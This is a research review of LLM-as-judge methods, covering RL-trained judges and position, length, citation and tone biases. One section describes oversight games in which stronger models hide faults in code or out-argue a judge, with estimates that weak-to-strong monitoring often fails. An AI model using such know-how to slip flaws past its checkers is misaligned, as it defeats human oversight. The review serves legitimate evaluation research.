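In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the attempts that earned a reward more likely. To apply this to judging, a developer needs many pairs of answers in which the better one is already known.

*J1*, a paper from Meta, trained a judge on 22,000 pairs of better and worse answers, made without human labels. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer was one that missed the known solution. For 17,000 requests from real users, which have no answer key, a model altered each request and answered the altered version, so the worse answer was fluent but addressed the wrong request. The judge wrote out its reasoning and then a verdict, earning 1 point for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. No one told it how to reason, but during training it learned to list criteria, write its own reference answer and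 recheck the responses.

On JudgeBench, reinforcement learning raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge from 32.3% to 42.0% and a 70-billion-parameter one from 48.6% to 60.0%, counting a judgment as correct only if the judge picked the right answer in both orders. EvalPlanner, a judge trained from the same 70-billion-parameter model on the same pairs with an earlier method, reached 56.6%. So reinforcement learning itself accounts for perhaps three or four points of the larger judge's improvement, and the rest could come from any sensible training on these pairs.

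Copying another model's reasoning worked less well. A version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama trained to imitate long reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, scored 46.0%, slightly below the original model's score. DeepSeek-R1 scored 68.9% and OpenAI's o1-mini 64.2%, both without training as judges. Training as a judge helped Llama catch up with these models, but general reasoning ability still mattered more.

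DeepSeek trained its 27-billion-parameter judge, DeepSeek-GRM, on far more data, starting with 1.27 million judging examples and then using 237,000 more for reinforcement learning. *J1* uses scores from earlier papers to compare it with other judges on PPE Correctness, a set of 12,700 pairs with checkable answers. Only one verdict per pair counts, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Accuracy, PPE Correctness |
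|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM 27B, one evaluation | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek-GRM 27B, 32 evaluations combined | 63.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no judge training | 65.7% |
| DeepSeek-BTRM 27B, score only | 66.7% |
| J1 70B | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.5% |

The models differ in size and starting point, so the table can't show which training method is best. But it does give evidence that written reasoning doesn't always help. DeepSeek-BTRM, an ordinary preference model that scores each answer without explanation, did better than DeepSeek-GRM even when DeepSeek-GRM had 32 attempts. The two models are the same size and were trained on the same number of preference pairs.

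Tan and colleagues tested five preference models on JudgeBench, and these also did well, scoring between 59% and 64%. One, built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, reached 62.3%, while the ordinary Llama model scored 40.9% as a judge. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that a weak model can learn to check a stronger one.

The scoring rule favours preference models. They score each answer separately, so swapping the answers cannot change their verdict. A preference model that guessed at random would get 50%, while a judge that guessed at random in each order would get 25%. On coding, four of the five preference models scored exactly 50%, the same as random guessing.

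### When the candidates improve too

All the JudgeBench scores above come from judging answers that GPT-4o wrote in 2024, so the rise in kappa from 0.309 to 0.875 measures only absolute progress, not progress relative to the models being judged. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 21 months after GPT-4o and can probably solve many of the questions that were difficult for GPT-4o. The questions and answers have also been public since 2024, so newer judges may have seen some of them in training.

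To test the effect of changing which model's answers are judged, Tan and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark with 270 pairs of answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Among judges without extended reasoning, Claude had scored highest on GPT-4o's answers, with 64.3%, but it scored 44.8% on its own. The new set's larger share of exam questions explains almost none of the drop, because Claude had scored between 62% and 66% in every subject on the original set.

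Part of the drop comes from the design, which selects questions that the candidate itself finds difficult. GPT-4o did not have that disadvantage on the new pairs, but it still scored slightly lower than before (53.9%, down from 56.6%). Tan and colleagues infer that a stronger candidate writes wrong answers that are harder to spot. A difference of less than three points on a few hundred pairs is weak evidence for this. The drop in Claude's own score is much too large to be due to chance, and it matters to any developer whose best judge is also its best candidate.

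Engels and colleagues varied the strength of both sides more systematically. In their debate game, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge without access to any source text decides who is right. They tested 13 models, from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to a 2025 version of GPT-4o, and gave each one a rating as a judge and another as a debater. These are Elo ratings, as in chess. If the judge's rating is E_G and the debaters' rating is E_H, the judge's chance of choosing correctly is

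p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

With equal ratings the chance is 50%, and a judge rated 200 points above the debaters is right 76% of the time.

On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no more successful as debaters. Two of the three other question sets gave similar results, and on the third neither ability changed much. Making both debaters stronger therefore did little to mislead a given judge, presumably because the model defending the right answer also improved. This result may not carry over to ordinary judging, where nobody argues against the wrong answer, and each set had only 20 questions.

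Engels and colleagues then used the fitted ratings to estimate how well oversight would work across a gap of 400 points in general ability on Chatbot Arena, where users would prefer the weaker model's answer only about 9% of the time. The estimate assumes a chain in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Even with the best number of steps, the estimate for debate is 51.7%, barely better than chance, and it approaches 50% as the gap grows.

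No one has measured a judge's accuracy at that gap. The models in the debate game spanned only 274 points, so the 51.7% figure relies on the fitted lines continuing beyond the data.

Another of their games is closer to checking correctness. One model, the writer, hides a fault in a working program so that it gives a wrong result on one chosen input, and another model, the checker, decides whether the program contains such a fault. The writer's rating rose faster with general ability than the checker's, and the estimated success rate of oversight at a 400-point gap is only 10.0%. This estimate is also far from anything observed, since even the strongest writers won little more than half of the actual games against the weakest checkers.

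The stronger writers won more often mainly because more of their hidden faults worked. Checkers were no more likely to miss a fault that worked when a stronger model had written it. This is mildly encouraging for judges, but the faults were simple enough that people could often see them. The faults were also deliberate, whereas an ordinary candidate makes mistakes while trying to answer correctly.

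## Preference for the answer shown first or second

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, so swapping the order of two answers can change the verdict. This bias lowered the JudgeBench scores reported above that depended on a judge's verdicts in both orders.

### Flip rate and aggregate bias

To test for position bias, researchers show the judge each pair twice and swap the answers the second time. The *flip rate* is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes. *Aggregate position bias* measures whether the judge leans towards one position overall:

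aggregate bias = |P(first answer wins) − 0.5|

Here P(first answer wins) is the share of all verdicts, over both orders, that go to the answer in first place.

A judge can have zero aggregate bias even if swapping the order of the answers changes its verdict on 30% of pairs. Suppose it sees 100 pairs in both orders and never calls a tie. On 70 pairs it picks the same answer both times, and because that answer appears once in each position, each position gets 70 verdicts. On the other 30 pairs the judge flips, picking the first position both times on 15 pairs and the second both times on 15, which adds 30 verdicts to each position. Each position therefore gets 100 of the 200 verdicts.

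If all 30 flips favoured the first position instead, the totals would be 130 and 70, and the aggregate bias would be 0.15. Without ties, aggregate bias cannot exceed half the flip rate.

Norman and colleagues measured aggregate bias for all 21 judges on MT-Bench, and flip rates for 17 of them on both MT-Bench and JudgeBench. The last column below gives repeatability, or how well a judge's verdicts agree when it judges the same items again (1 is perfect agreement).

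| Judge | Aggregate bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Repeatability, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.958 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 | 13.7% | 19.6% | 0.889 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 0.888 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.977 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 12.3% | 16.4% | 0.935 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% | 0.954 |
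| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.932 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 | 8.8% | 18.8% | 0.916 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.988 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.992 |

MiniMax M2.7 resembles the judge whose flips cancel out, since it flips on 18.1% of MT-Bench pairs but has almost no overall lean. Qwen 3 8B flips about as often but has the largest lean in the study. Some of MiniMax's flips may have nothing to do with position, because it also had the lowest repeatability of the 17 judges. If a judge's verdicts sometimes change at random, some will also change when the answers are swapped.

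The published bias for Qwen 3 8B is twice what the formula allows, which is half of 18.9%, or about 0.095. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the same problem. Ties could explain this, because a judge that declares many ties can exceed the limit. The published figures could also be the gap between the two positions' shares, which is twice the distance of either share from one half. Either way, the figures are safer to use for comparing judges than as exact percentages.

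### Why close pairs flip

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, describe position bias with a simple model. Let θ be the judge's preference for answer A based on content, with negative values favouring B, and let β be its lean towards whichever answer comes first. The log-odds of choosing A over B (the natural logarithm of the odds) are then

- 2θ + 2β when A comes first
- 2θ − 2β when A comes second

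If A is only slightly better than B (θ = 0.2), a judge with β = 0.5 picks A 80% of the time when A comes first and 35% of the time when it comes second, so the more likely verdict depends on the order. If A is clearly better (θ = 1.5), the figures are 98% and 88%, so A is the more likely pick in both orders. By the two equations, the more likely verdict changes with the order only when the preference based on content is weaker than the bias.

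Repeated trials on closely matched answers fit this account. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each, with the order randomized. The answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when the judges scored them separately. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's majority verdict for that pair. This flip rate, as Yagubyan calls it, combines the effect of order with random variation. Pairs with almost equal scores often had the least stable verdicts. On roughly a third of the pairs, all 50 verdicts agreed.

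On JudgeBench, two answers can also look about equally good to a judge that can't check which is correct, and their order can then decide the verdict. This would explain why the median flip rate rises from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, and why Llama 3.3 70B's more than triples. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two best judges on JudgeBench, flip less often there than on MT-Bench, which includes pairs that people rated as ties.

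### Larger and newer judges

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) tested three sizes of PaLM 2, a family of Google models from 2023, on choosing the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. The models wrote out their reasoning before each choice. When the researchers swapped the order of the summaries, the largest model chose the same position again, and therefore the other summary, on 18% of pairs, the middle one on 21% and the smallest on 56%. For this task the researchers had kept only pairs on which human annotators felt confident, so the smallest model changed its preferred summary on most pairs even though people saw a clear difference.

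The direction of the bias also changed with size. When swapping the order of the summaries changed a model's choice, the largest model favoured the first summary 94% of the time, while the middle and smallest models favoured the second 91% and 99% of the time. A correction fitted to one size would therefore have increased the bias at another.

Yang and colleagues found a similar decline among newer models. On LLMBar's pairs, which are built to mislead a judge, the flip rate fell from 32.0% for Qwen3 1.7B to between 11.7% and 14.7% for the four MiniMax releases. The newest of these, M2.7, was at 14.7%. Across all eight judges, the flip rate fell almost linearly as accuracy rose (correlation −0.957).

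Yang and colleagues tested eight judges from two families on one dataset, which is too narrow a sample to show why this happens, and they call it an association, not a mechanism. Part of the link is arithmetic. A judge that flips between a right and a wrong answer is wrong in one of the two orders, so every flip lowers its accuracy. Still, the pattern holds in a more varied group. Norman and colleagues published kappas and flip rates for 17 judges on JudgeBench, and the two measures have a correlation of about −0.89.

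Aggregate bias follows capability less closely. The bias of OpenAI's flagship judges rose from 0.045 for GPT-4o to 0.053 for GPT-4.1 and 0.083 for GPT-5.4, while they got much better at judging correctness. GPT-5.4-mini had a bias of only 0.013, although it is a weaker judge than GPT-5.4 and flips more often. DeepSeek V3.2 had the third-highest kappa on MT-Bench and the third-highest bias, 0.094.

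Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest bias of all, 0.002, while the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.125. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because Norman and colleagues gave Pro a small reasoning allowance of 128 tokens (word fragments) and gave Flash none.

A judge's bias on one task may also be a poor predictor of its bias on another. Zhang and colleagues had three judges compare 1,000 pairs of news summaries from the SummEval dataset, with each pair shown in both orders. Order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on 908 pairs. On 794 of these it chose whichever summary came second, and on one it chose whichever came first. On the rest its verdict changed in other ways, such as from a preference in one order to a tie in the other. The formula above gives an aggregate bias of roughly 0.4, about ten times this judge's figure on MT-Bench.

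GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash were less sensitive to order than Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-4o-mini's verdict depended on the order for 329 pairs, mostly favouring whichever summary came second, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's for 142. Zhang and colleagues estimated each judge's lean towards one position, β, at −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, where negative values mean a lean towards second place. In their model, the likelier verdict stays the same in both orders only if the judge prefers one summary on content by odds of at least about 110 to 1 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3 to 1 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.25 to 1 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

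Summaries of the same article may be more alike than two chat answers are, which would give position more influence. The prompts also differed, and neither study shows which difference mattered.

Yagubyan reports the opposite preference for GPT-4o-mini: the first answer won the majority of verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. This may reflect a preference for the particular answers labelled A rather than for the first position. If the order did vary at random across the 50 trials, a judge that followed position would have split its votes between the two answers, but GPT-4o-mini's median rate of minority verdicts was only 4%.

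### Judges that reason first

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* that thinking models are "nearly immune" to position bias. They tested models on multiple-choice questions and questions about a set of 20 documents, not on comparing two answers.

For the multiple-choice test, the researchers ran MMLU exam questions four times, placing the correct option at A, then B, C and D. They measured the gap between a model's accuracy at its best and worst placements. With thinking mode off, the gap averaged 20.7 points for Qwen3 1.7B over four prompt formats and 4.4 points for GPT-5.2. The gap did not shrink steadily with size, since Qwen3 32B had a smaller gap (3.8 points) than the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model (6.6).

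Adding the instruction "Let's think step by step" cut the smallest model's gap from 15.3 points to 5.1, but left GPT-5.2's at 3.6. The multiple-choice evidence on full thinking mode comes from two DeepSeek models. Thinking reduced the gap for DeepSeek V3.2, while DeepSeek V4 had little gap even without it.

There are two reasons to doubt that this immunity extends to judges. First, a model can solve an exam question before looking at the options, so their order hardly matters. When it compares two travel blog posts, it has no solution to find first, and if the posts are equally good, more reasoning won't reveal a winner. Second, the gap in accuracy is an aggregate measure. A model could change its answer on many questions and still be equally accurate at every placement, just as a judge's flips can cancel out.

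Norman and colleagues did not directly test how reasoning affects paired judging. They predicted that three thinking models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, would each have a bias below 0.05, but only Gemini did. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 ran with reasoning off, and Gemini had a small reasoning allowance, so the failed prediction isn't evidence that reasoning doesn't help. Answer order still clearly affected MiniMax M2.7 and GPT-oss 120B, whose settings list no limit on reasoning. They changed their verdicts on 15.6% and 11.5% of JudgeBench pairs, respectively, when the answers were swapped.

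GPT-5.2's gap also varied by language. With the step-by-step instruction, it was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. Norman and colleagues' three benchmarks are all in English, so their low bias figures may not hold for judges working in other languages.

### What judging both orders can repair

Position bias is most harmful when one candidate's answers always come first. Suppose two candidates are equally good, and a judge picks whichever answer comes first on 30 of 100 pairs and splits the other 70 evenly. The candidate shown first then wins 65 to 35. Randomizing the order for each pair removes this advantage on average, which is enough for ranking candidates over many questions, but it doesn't correct the verdict on any single pair.

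Judging each pair in both orders can separate the judge's preference for answer A (θ) from its lean towards whichever answer comes first (β). Zhang and colleagues show that with one order, only the sum θ + β can be estimated, so a strong preference for A looks the same as a strong lean towards first place. With two orders, adding the log-odds of choosing A cancels the bias and leaves 4θ, while subtracting them leaves 4β. This assumes that the judge's lean is the same on every pair.

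Researchers often average probabilities instead, as Lee and colleagues did with their PaLM 2 labels. The average still favours the answer that the judge prefers on content, but a strong bias makes that preference look weaker than it is. For example, a judge with Claude Haiku 4.5's β of −2.35 and a moderate preference for answer A (θ = 0.5) picks A over B about 2% of the time when A comes first and 99.7% of the time when A comes second. The average is 51%, although a judge with the same preference and no bias would pick A 73% of the time.

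Many judges return only a verdict, without probabilities. If the verdict changes when the answers swap places, each answer gets one vote, and the usual solution is to record a tie. This avoids a biased verdict but doesn't show which answer the judge would prefer without the bias. It also doesn't distinguish equally good answers from answers the judge couldn't tell apart. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on the news summaries, about four pairs in five would be recorded as ties, and each pair would need two judgments instead of one.

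Swapping the answers also can't detect a mistake that the judge makes in both orders. Qwen3 1.7B was right on 46.3% of the LLMBar pairs and changed its verdict after a swap on 32.0%. If its accuracy is about the same in each order, it was right both times on roughly 30% of pairs and wrong both times on roughly 38%. A test for position bias would count those 38% as stable verdicts.

### Repeatable but biased

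Repeating a question with the answers in the same order measures random variation in a judge's choices, so it doesn't detect position bias, which is systematic. A judge that always picked the first answer would have perfect repeatability without reading either one. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability on MT-Bench (0.992), the largest position bias, and the third-lowest kappa on JudgeBench out of 21 judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash was similar, with a repeatability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125.

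Norman and colleagues ran every judge at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness by making a model choose its most likely next word each time. Any preference a judge has for the first or second answer then shows up in the same way on every run, so the combination of consistency and bias that they call a "consistency–bias paradox" is to be expected.

Taking the majority of several verdicts has the same limit. If the answers stay in one order, more votes would only make the biased verdict more certain, so a developer who collects several verdicts per pair should split them between the two orders. In trials that mixed the orders, Yagubyan found that 11 verdicts per pair were enough, on average, to reproduce the majority of 50 with 95% probability.

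Norman and colleagues recommend that when a judge's repeatability is above 0.95, developers confirm that its aggregate bias is below 0.10 before calling it reliable. The choice of test data matters as much as the threshold. Claude Haiku 4.5's bias on MT-Bench was well under 0.10, and a developer who relied on that figure would have had no warning of its behaviour on news summaries.

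## Preference for longer answers

Swapping the order of two answers doesn't change their quality, so if the verdict changes with the order, the judge has made an error. Length is harder to test because a longer answer usually contains more information. A longer travel blog post may describe more places, and someone who wants detail would be right to prefer it. A preference for longer answers is a *length bias* (many papers call it "verbosity bias") only when it is stronger than any gain in quality justifies.

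*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits a model's win rate into two parts. "Desirability" covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, and "information mass" is the amount of information in an answer. In controlled experiments, length affected verdicts by changing the information mass. A judge that picks the longer answer may therefore be responding to its extra information, which is a fault only if that information isn't useful to the user.

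### Three ways to measure it

The easiest measure of length bias is the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, which requires no new answers. But this correlation also reflects real differences in quality. Suppose the longer answer is better in 70 of 100 pairs. A perfect judge picks it 70 times, so its verdicts correlate with length even though it has no bias. Now suppose the longer answer is better in only 40 pairs, and a judge picks it in those 40 and, because of its length, in 10 of the other 60. This judge picks the longer answer 50 times, so the correlation is roughly zero despite the 10 wrong verdicts.

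In a padding test, researchers add text without new information to one answer and check whether the judge's verdict changes. Because they change the answer directly, they can show that the added text caused the change. But the result depends on which answer they pad. If the judge already prefers the better answer, padding the worse one can reveal only a bias toward longer answers, and padding the better one can reveal only a bias against them. Padding can also make an answer less clear, which changes its quality as well as its length.

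A length-controlled win rate estimates how often a candidate would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. It corrects a candidate's overall score but not the verdict on any single pair. It also removes the effect of anything correlated with length, including useful information.

### The regression behind length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. A candidate model and a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, answer each instruction. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, then gives the probability that the candidate's answer is better. The candidate's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

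In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked models to be either as concise or as detailed as possible, to test how easily a model could raise its score through length. The table shows win rates before and after their correction for length.

| Candidate | Concise | Concise, corrected | Standard | Standard, corrected | Detailed | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
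| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |

Without the correction, adding one sentence to the prompt changed GPT-4 Turbo's win rate by 41 points. Some of that change may be deserved, since asking for detail can also make an answer more useful.

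The correction starts from a model of the judge's verdicts. For candidate m, baseline b and instruction x, the log-odds that the judge prefers the candidate's answer are

(θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x

- θ_m − θ_b is the overall difference in quality between the two models, as the judge sees it.
- d is the length of the candidate's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function flattens out, so a difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a difference of two as only 0.96.
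- γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction, and ψ_m − ψ_b adjusts for how much that difficulty affects this candidate compared with the baseline.

Dubois and colleagues then calculate the corrected win rate in three steps:

1. They fit one regression to all models on the leaderboard, with ψ_m − ψ_b fixed at 1, and keep only the difficulty γ_x of each instruction.
2. They fit the other terms separately for each candidate. Adding a new model to the leaderboard therefore doesn't change the scores of the old ones.
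3. They set the length term to zero, convert the remaining log-odds to a probability for each instruction, and average the results.

The corrected win rate is therefore

100 × the average over x of logistic(θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x)

where the logistic function turns log-odds into a probability. For example, take a candidate with θ_m − θ_b = −0.4 and φ = 1 whose answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and ignore the instruction term. Its log-odds are −0.4 + 0.76 = 0.36, a 59% chance of winning. Without the length term they are −0.4, or 40%.

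A developer could try to exploit the correction by truncating a model's bad answers. The regression might then attribute the losses to length and raise the model's score. To prevent this, the researchers add a small penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first and to length only afterwards.

The equation also implies that the regression can't easily separate the effect of length from the difference in quality when a candidate's answers are longer than the baseline's by about the same amount on every instruction, because the length term is then nearly constant.

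The correction especially helps models that write briefly. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, climbed 20 places on the leaderboard. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with a p-value of 0.07 this improvement is only suggestive. Arena voters may also favour longer answers, so a close match with their ranking doesn't prove that the correction removed all length bias.

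### Padding tests from 2023 to 2026

Zheng and colleagues ran an early padding test on MT-Bench in 2023. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and inserted the rephrased copy before the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), and GPT-4 did so in 2 (8.7%). The gap is convincing despite the small sample, but the test covers only one crude kind of padding, and the models differ in more than size.

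Yang and colleagues added the same generic text to answers in LLMBar, a set of pairs built to mislead a judge. Their measure of verbosity bias was 0.547 for Qwen3 1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax releases. Better accuracy may explain part of the difference. Qwen3 1.7B gets 53.7% of the LLMBar pairs wrong even without the added text, so any measure that counts wrong verdicts would be high for it. The models also come from two families, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

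Reasoning before the verdict also seems to help small judges. Jayarao and colleagues had another model make the worse answer wordier in pairs with a checkable solution. Qwen3 4B's consistency under this change rose from 73.9% with thinking mode off to 83.5% with it on. The improvement was larger on hard chat comparisons (59.5% to 71.9%) than on mathematics and code (88.3% to 95.1%).

### Why near-zero correlations don't settle the matter

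Norman and colleagues applied the correlation measure to 21 judges on MT-Bench and found almost no correlation with answer length, with values from 0.0004 for MiniMax M2.7 to 0.0103 for GPT-4o-mini. They suggest that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially over the past two model generations, but warn that they tested only one prompt and one measure.

Their own data show no such fall. The correlation is 0.0031 for GPT-4o, from 2024, and 0.0032 for Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026. The suggestion comes from comparing these correlations with estimates in earlier studies, which measured the influence of length and style differently.

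The length correlations show no trend with capability either. Judging MT-Bench's 2,391 pairs in both orders gives about 4,800 verdicts, so random error alone would typically move a correlation by about 0.014. All 21 values are smaller than that. Qwen 3 8B, one of the weakest judges on JudgeBench, has a length correlation of 0.0011, below that of Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest. Across the 21 judges, a higher kappa on JudgeBench goes with a slightly lower length correlation (the correlation between the two is −0.33), but this depends mostly on two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral 8x22B.

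These near-zero correlations are consistent with the padding effect of 0.13 to 0.547 that Yang and colleagues measured, because the two results are on different scales and measure different things. Yang and colleagues added empty text to answers in pairs designed to be misleading, and their largest effect came from a judge much smaller than any that Norman and colleagues tested. MT-Bench contains ordinary answers, which differ in quality as well as length. Perhaps few of the longer ones contain much empty text, in which case a judge that is easily misled by padding could still show no correlation. Opposite effects can also cancel out, for instance if a judge rewards useful detail and penalises repetition.

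The way researchers combine the two orders could also produce a near-zero result. Suppose one answer is 200 words longer than the other, and the judge prefers it in both orders. The verdict is "A" in one order and "B" in the other. If researchers don't reverse the sign of the length difference when they swap the answers, the two verdicts cancel, and every judge with stable verdicts gets a correlation near zero, however strongly it favors longer answers. Norman and colleagues' definition of their measure doesn't specify whether they reversed the sign. Their calculation is worth checking because length also influences human preferences, and these judges agree with people on about 80% or more of the MT-Bench pairs that have a winner.

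### Recent judges penalise padding

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that padding still affects judges. It used 500 questions with definite answers, taken from CALM, an earlier benchmark of judge biases. Each question has two correct answers of similar length, both written by GPT-4 Turbo, one of them deliberately less clear. GPT-4 Turbo then added redundant sentences to either the clearer or the less clear answer. The judges were prompted to ignore length. The table shows how often each judge picked the clearer answer.

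| Judge | No padding | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 98% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 97% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 98% | 87% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 99% | 81% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo favours the padded answer, whether it is the better or the worse one. The five judges from 2026 penalise padding, and they lose between 10 and 19 points of accuracy when the better answer is padded. On this test, padding affects them more than it affects GPT-4o. They would have seemed almost unaffected if the researchers had padded only the worse answer, as CALM did.

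The penalty for padding may not be a bias, because length is hard to separate from quality. The better answer was better because it was clearer, and padding makes an answer less clear. Nobody checked whether people would still prefer the padded answer, so some of the changed verdicts may be right.

### Citations, tone and formatting

Lukassen and colleagues also tested other features of an answer's presentation. In 150 pairs, they attached a source invented by GPT-4 Turbo (a book, a web address or a quotation from a famous person) to the better or the worse answer. For another 150 pairs, they used CALM's versions of the answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. The table gives accuracy, with the median for the five judges from 2026.

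| Feature added | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | 2026 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| No citation | 59% | 62% | 67% |
| Citation on the worse answer | 47% | 75% | 89% |
| Citation on the better answer | 65% | 48% | 31% |
| No emotional tone | 87% | 99% | 97% |
| Tone on the worse answer | 82% | 99% | 99% |
| Tone on the better answer | 71% | 38% | 30% |

Citations follow the same pattern as padding. GPT-3.5 Turbo rates an answer higher when it cites an invented source, while the newer judges rate it lower. The newer judges' accuracy rises to 89% when the citation is on the worse answer but falls to 31% when it is on the better one, so the rise doesn't reflect better judgement. Some of the invented sources were implausible, such as a Nelson Mandela quotation about a bird leaving its nest, and a careful human might also mark an answer down for one. A test with real citations would show whether the judges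 penalise citations in general or only suspicious ones.

Emotional tone had the largest effect on the newer judges. Even a cheerful rewrite of the better answer changed 44% of verdicts for the median 2026 judge, and an angry one changed 80%. These rewrites may also have made the answers less clear, so tone may not explain all of the changed verdicts.

Judges that write no explanation also react to tone. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of text. Giving the better answer an emotional tone cut their median accuracy from 99% to 42%. Two of the models, Clef and Perplexity Decider, are built on Qwen3.8-27B. A false claim that most people preferred the worse answer changed 26 or 27 of every 100 of their verdicts beyond random variation, compared with 6 for Qwen3.8-27B itself. Adapting a model into a cheaper judge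 can therefore bring back a weakness that the original model had mostly lost.

Lukassen and colleagues did not test formatting, but they cite an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, from 2024, in which rich formatting and fake references swayed both model judges and people. Lukassen and colleagues tested four tones, none of them confident, so their results don't show whether current judges trust an answer more when it sounds confident.

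## Model feedback as training labels for helpfulness and harmlessness

Developers also train other models on a judge's verdicts, which are then called *AI feedback*: preference labels that come from a model instead of a human annotator. Errors matter more in training, where the candidate learns from a wrong verdict, than on a benchmark, where a wrong verdict slightly changes the candidate's score.

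As with grading, the main reason to use model labels is that they are cheaper than human ones. Lee and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 rates, a GPT-4 label cost $0.06, even with each pair judged in both orders, compared with $0.67 for a human label.

### From two answers to a trained assistant

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, describe how the AI company Anthropic trained an assistant this way. Their "constitution" is a short list of written principles. They kept human labels for helpfulness, but a model supplied every label for harmlessness. After a preliminary round in which the assistant revised its own harmful answers, training followed four steps:

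1. **Sample two answers.** The assistant answers each prompt twice. The researchers used 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. People wrote 42,496 of them and a model wrote the rest.
2. **Choose by a principle.** Another model, the labeler, reads the conversation, both answers and one of 16 principles, such as "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" The label is the probability that the labeler gives to "A" rather than "B", for example 0.6.
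3. **Train a preference model.** This model learns to give each answer a score, r, so that the difference between two scores predicts the label.
4. **Train the assistant.** The assistant writes new answers and learns by reinforcement learning, with the preference model's scores as the reward.

In step 3, the preference model turns two scores into a probability that A is better, logistic(r_A − r_B). If the label is q, the best fit is

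r_A − r_B = ln(q / (1 − q))

A label of 0.6 therefore asks for a score gap of 0.41, and a label of 0.99 for a gap of 4.6.

In step 4, Lee and colleagues maximised the average of

(1 − β) · r − β · KL

where KL measures how far the assistant has moved from its starting version, and β was 0.05. The second term discourages the assistant from drifting into unnatural text that happens to score well.

When Bai and colleagues had the labeler reason step by step before choosing, it usually committed to one answer, which pushed its probabilities close to 0 or 1. Assistants trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues therefore limited the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6, which kept the target gap between two responses' scores to at most 0.41 in log-odds. This preserved the labeler's choice but discarded most of the information about how strongly it preferred one answer.

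### The forecast for models above 52 billion parameters

Before using a model as a labeler, Bai and colleagues tested whether models could recognise the better of two answers. Models already got well over 90% of the 221 existing pairs right, so the team wrote 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harms, for a total of 438.

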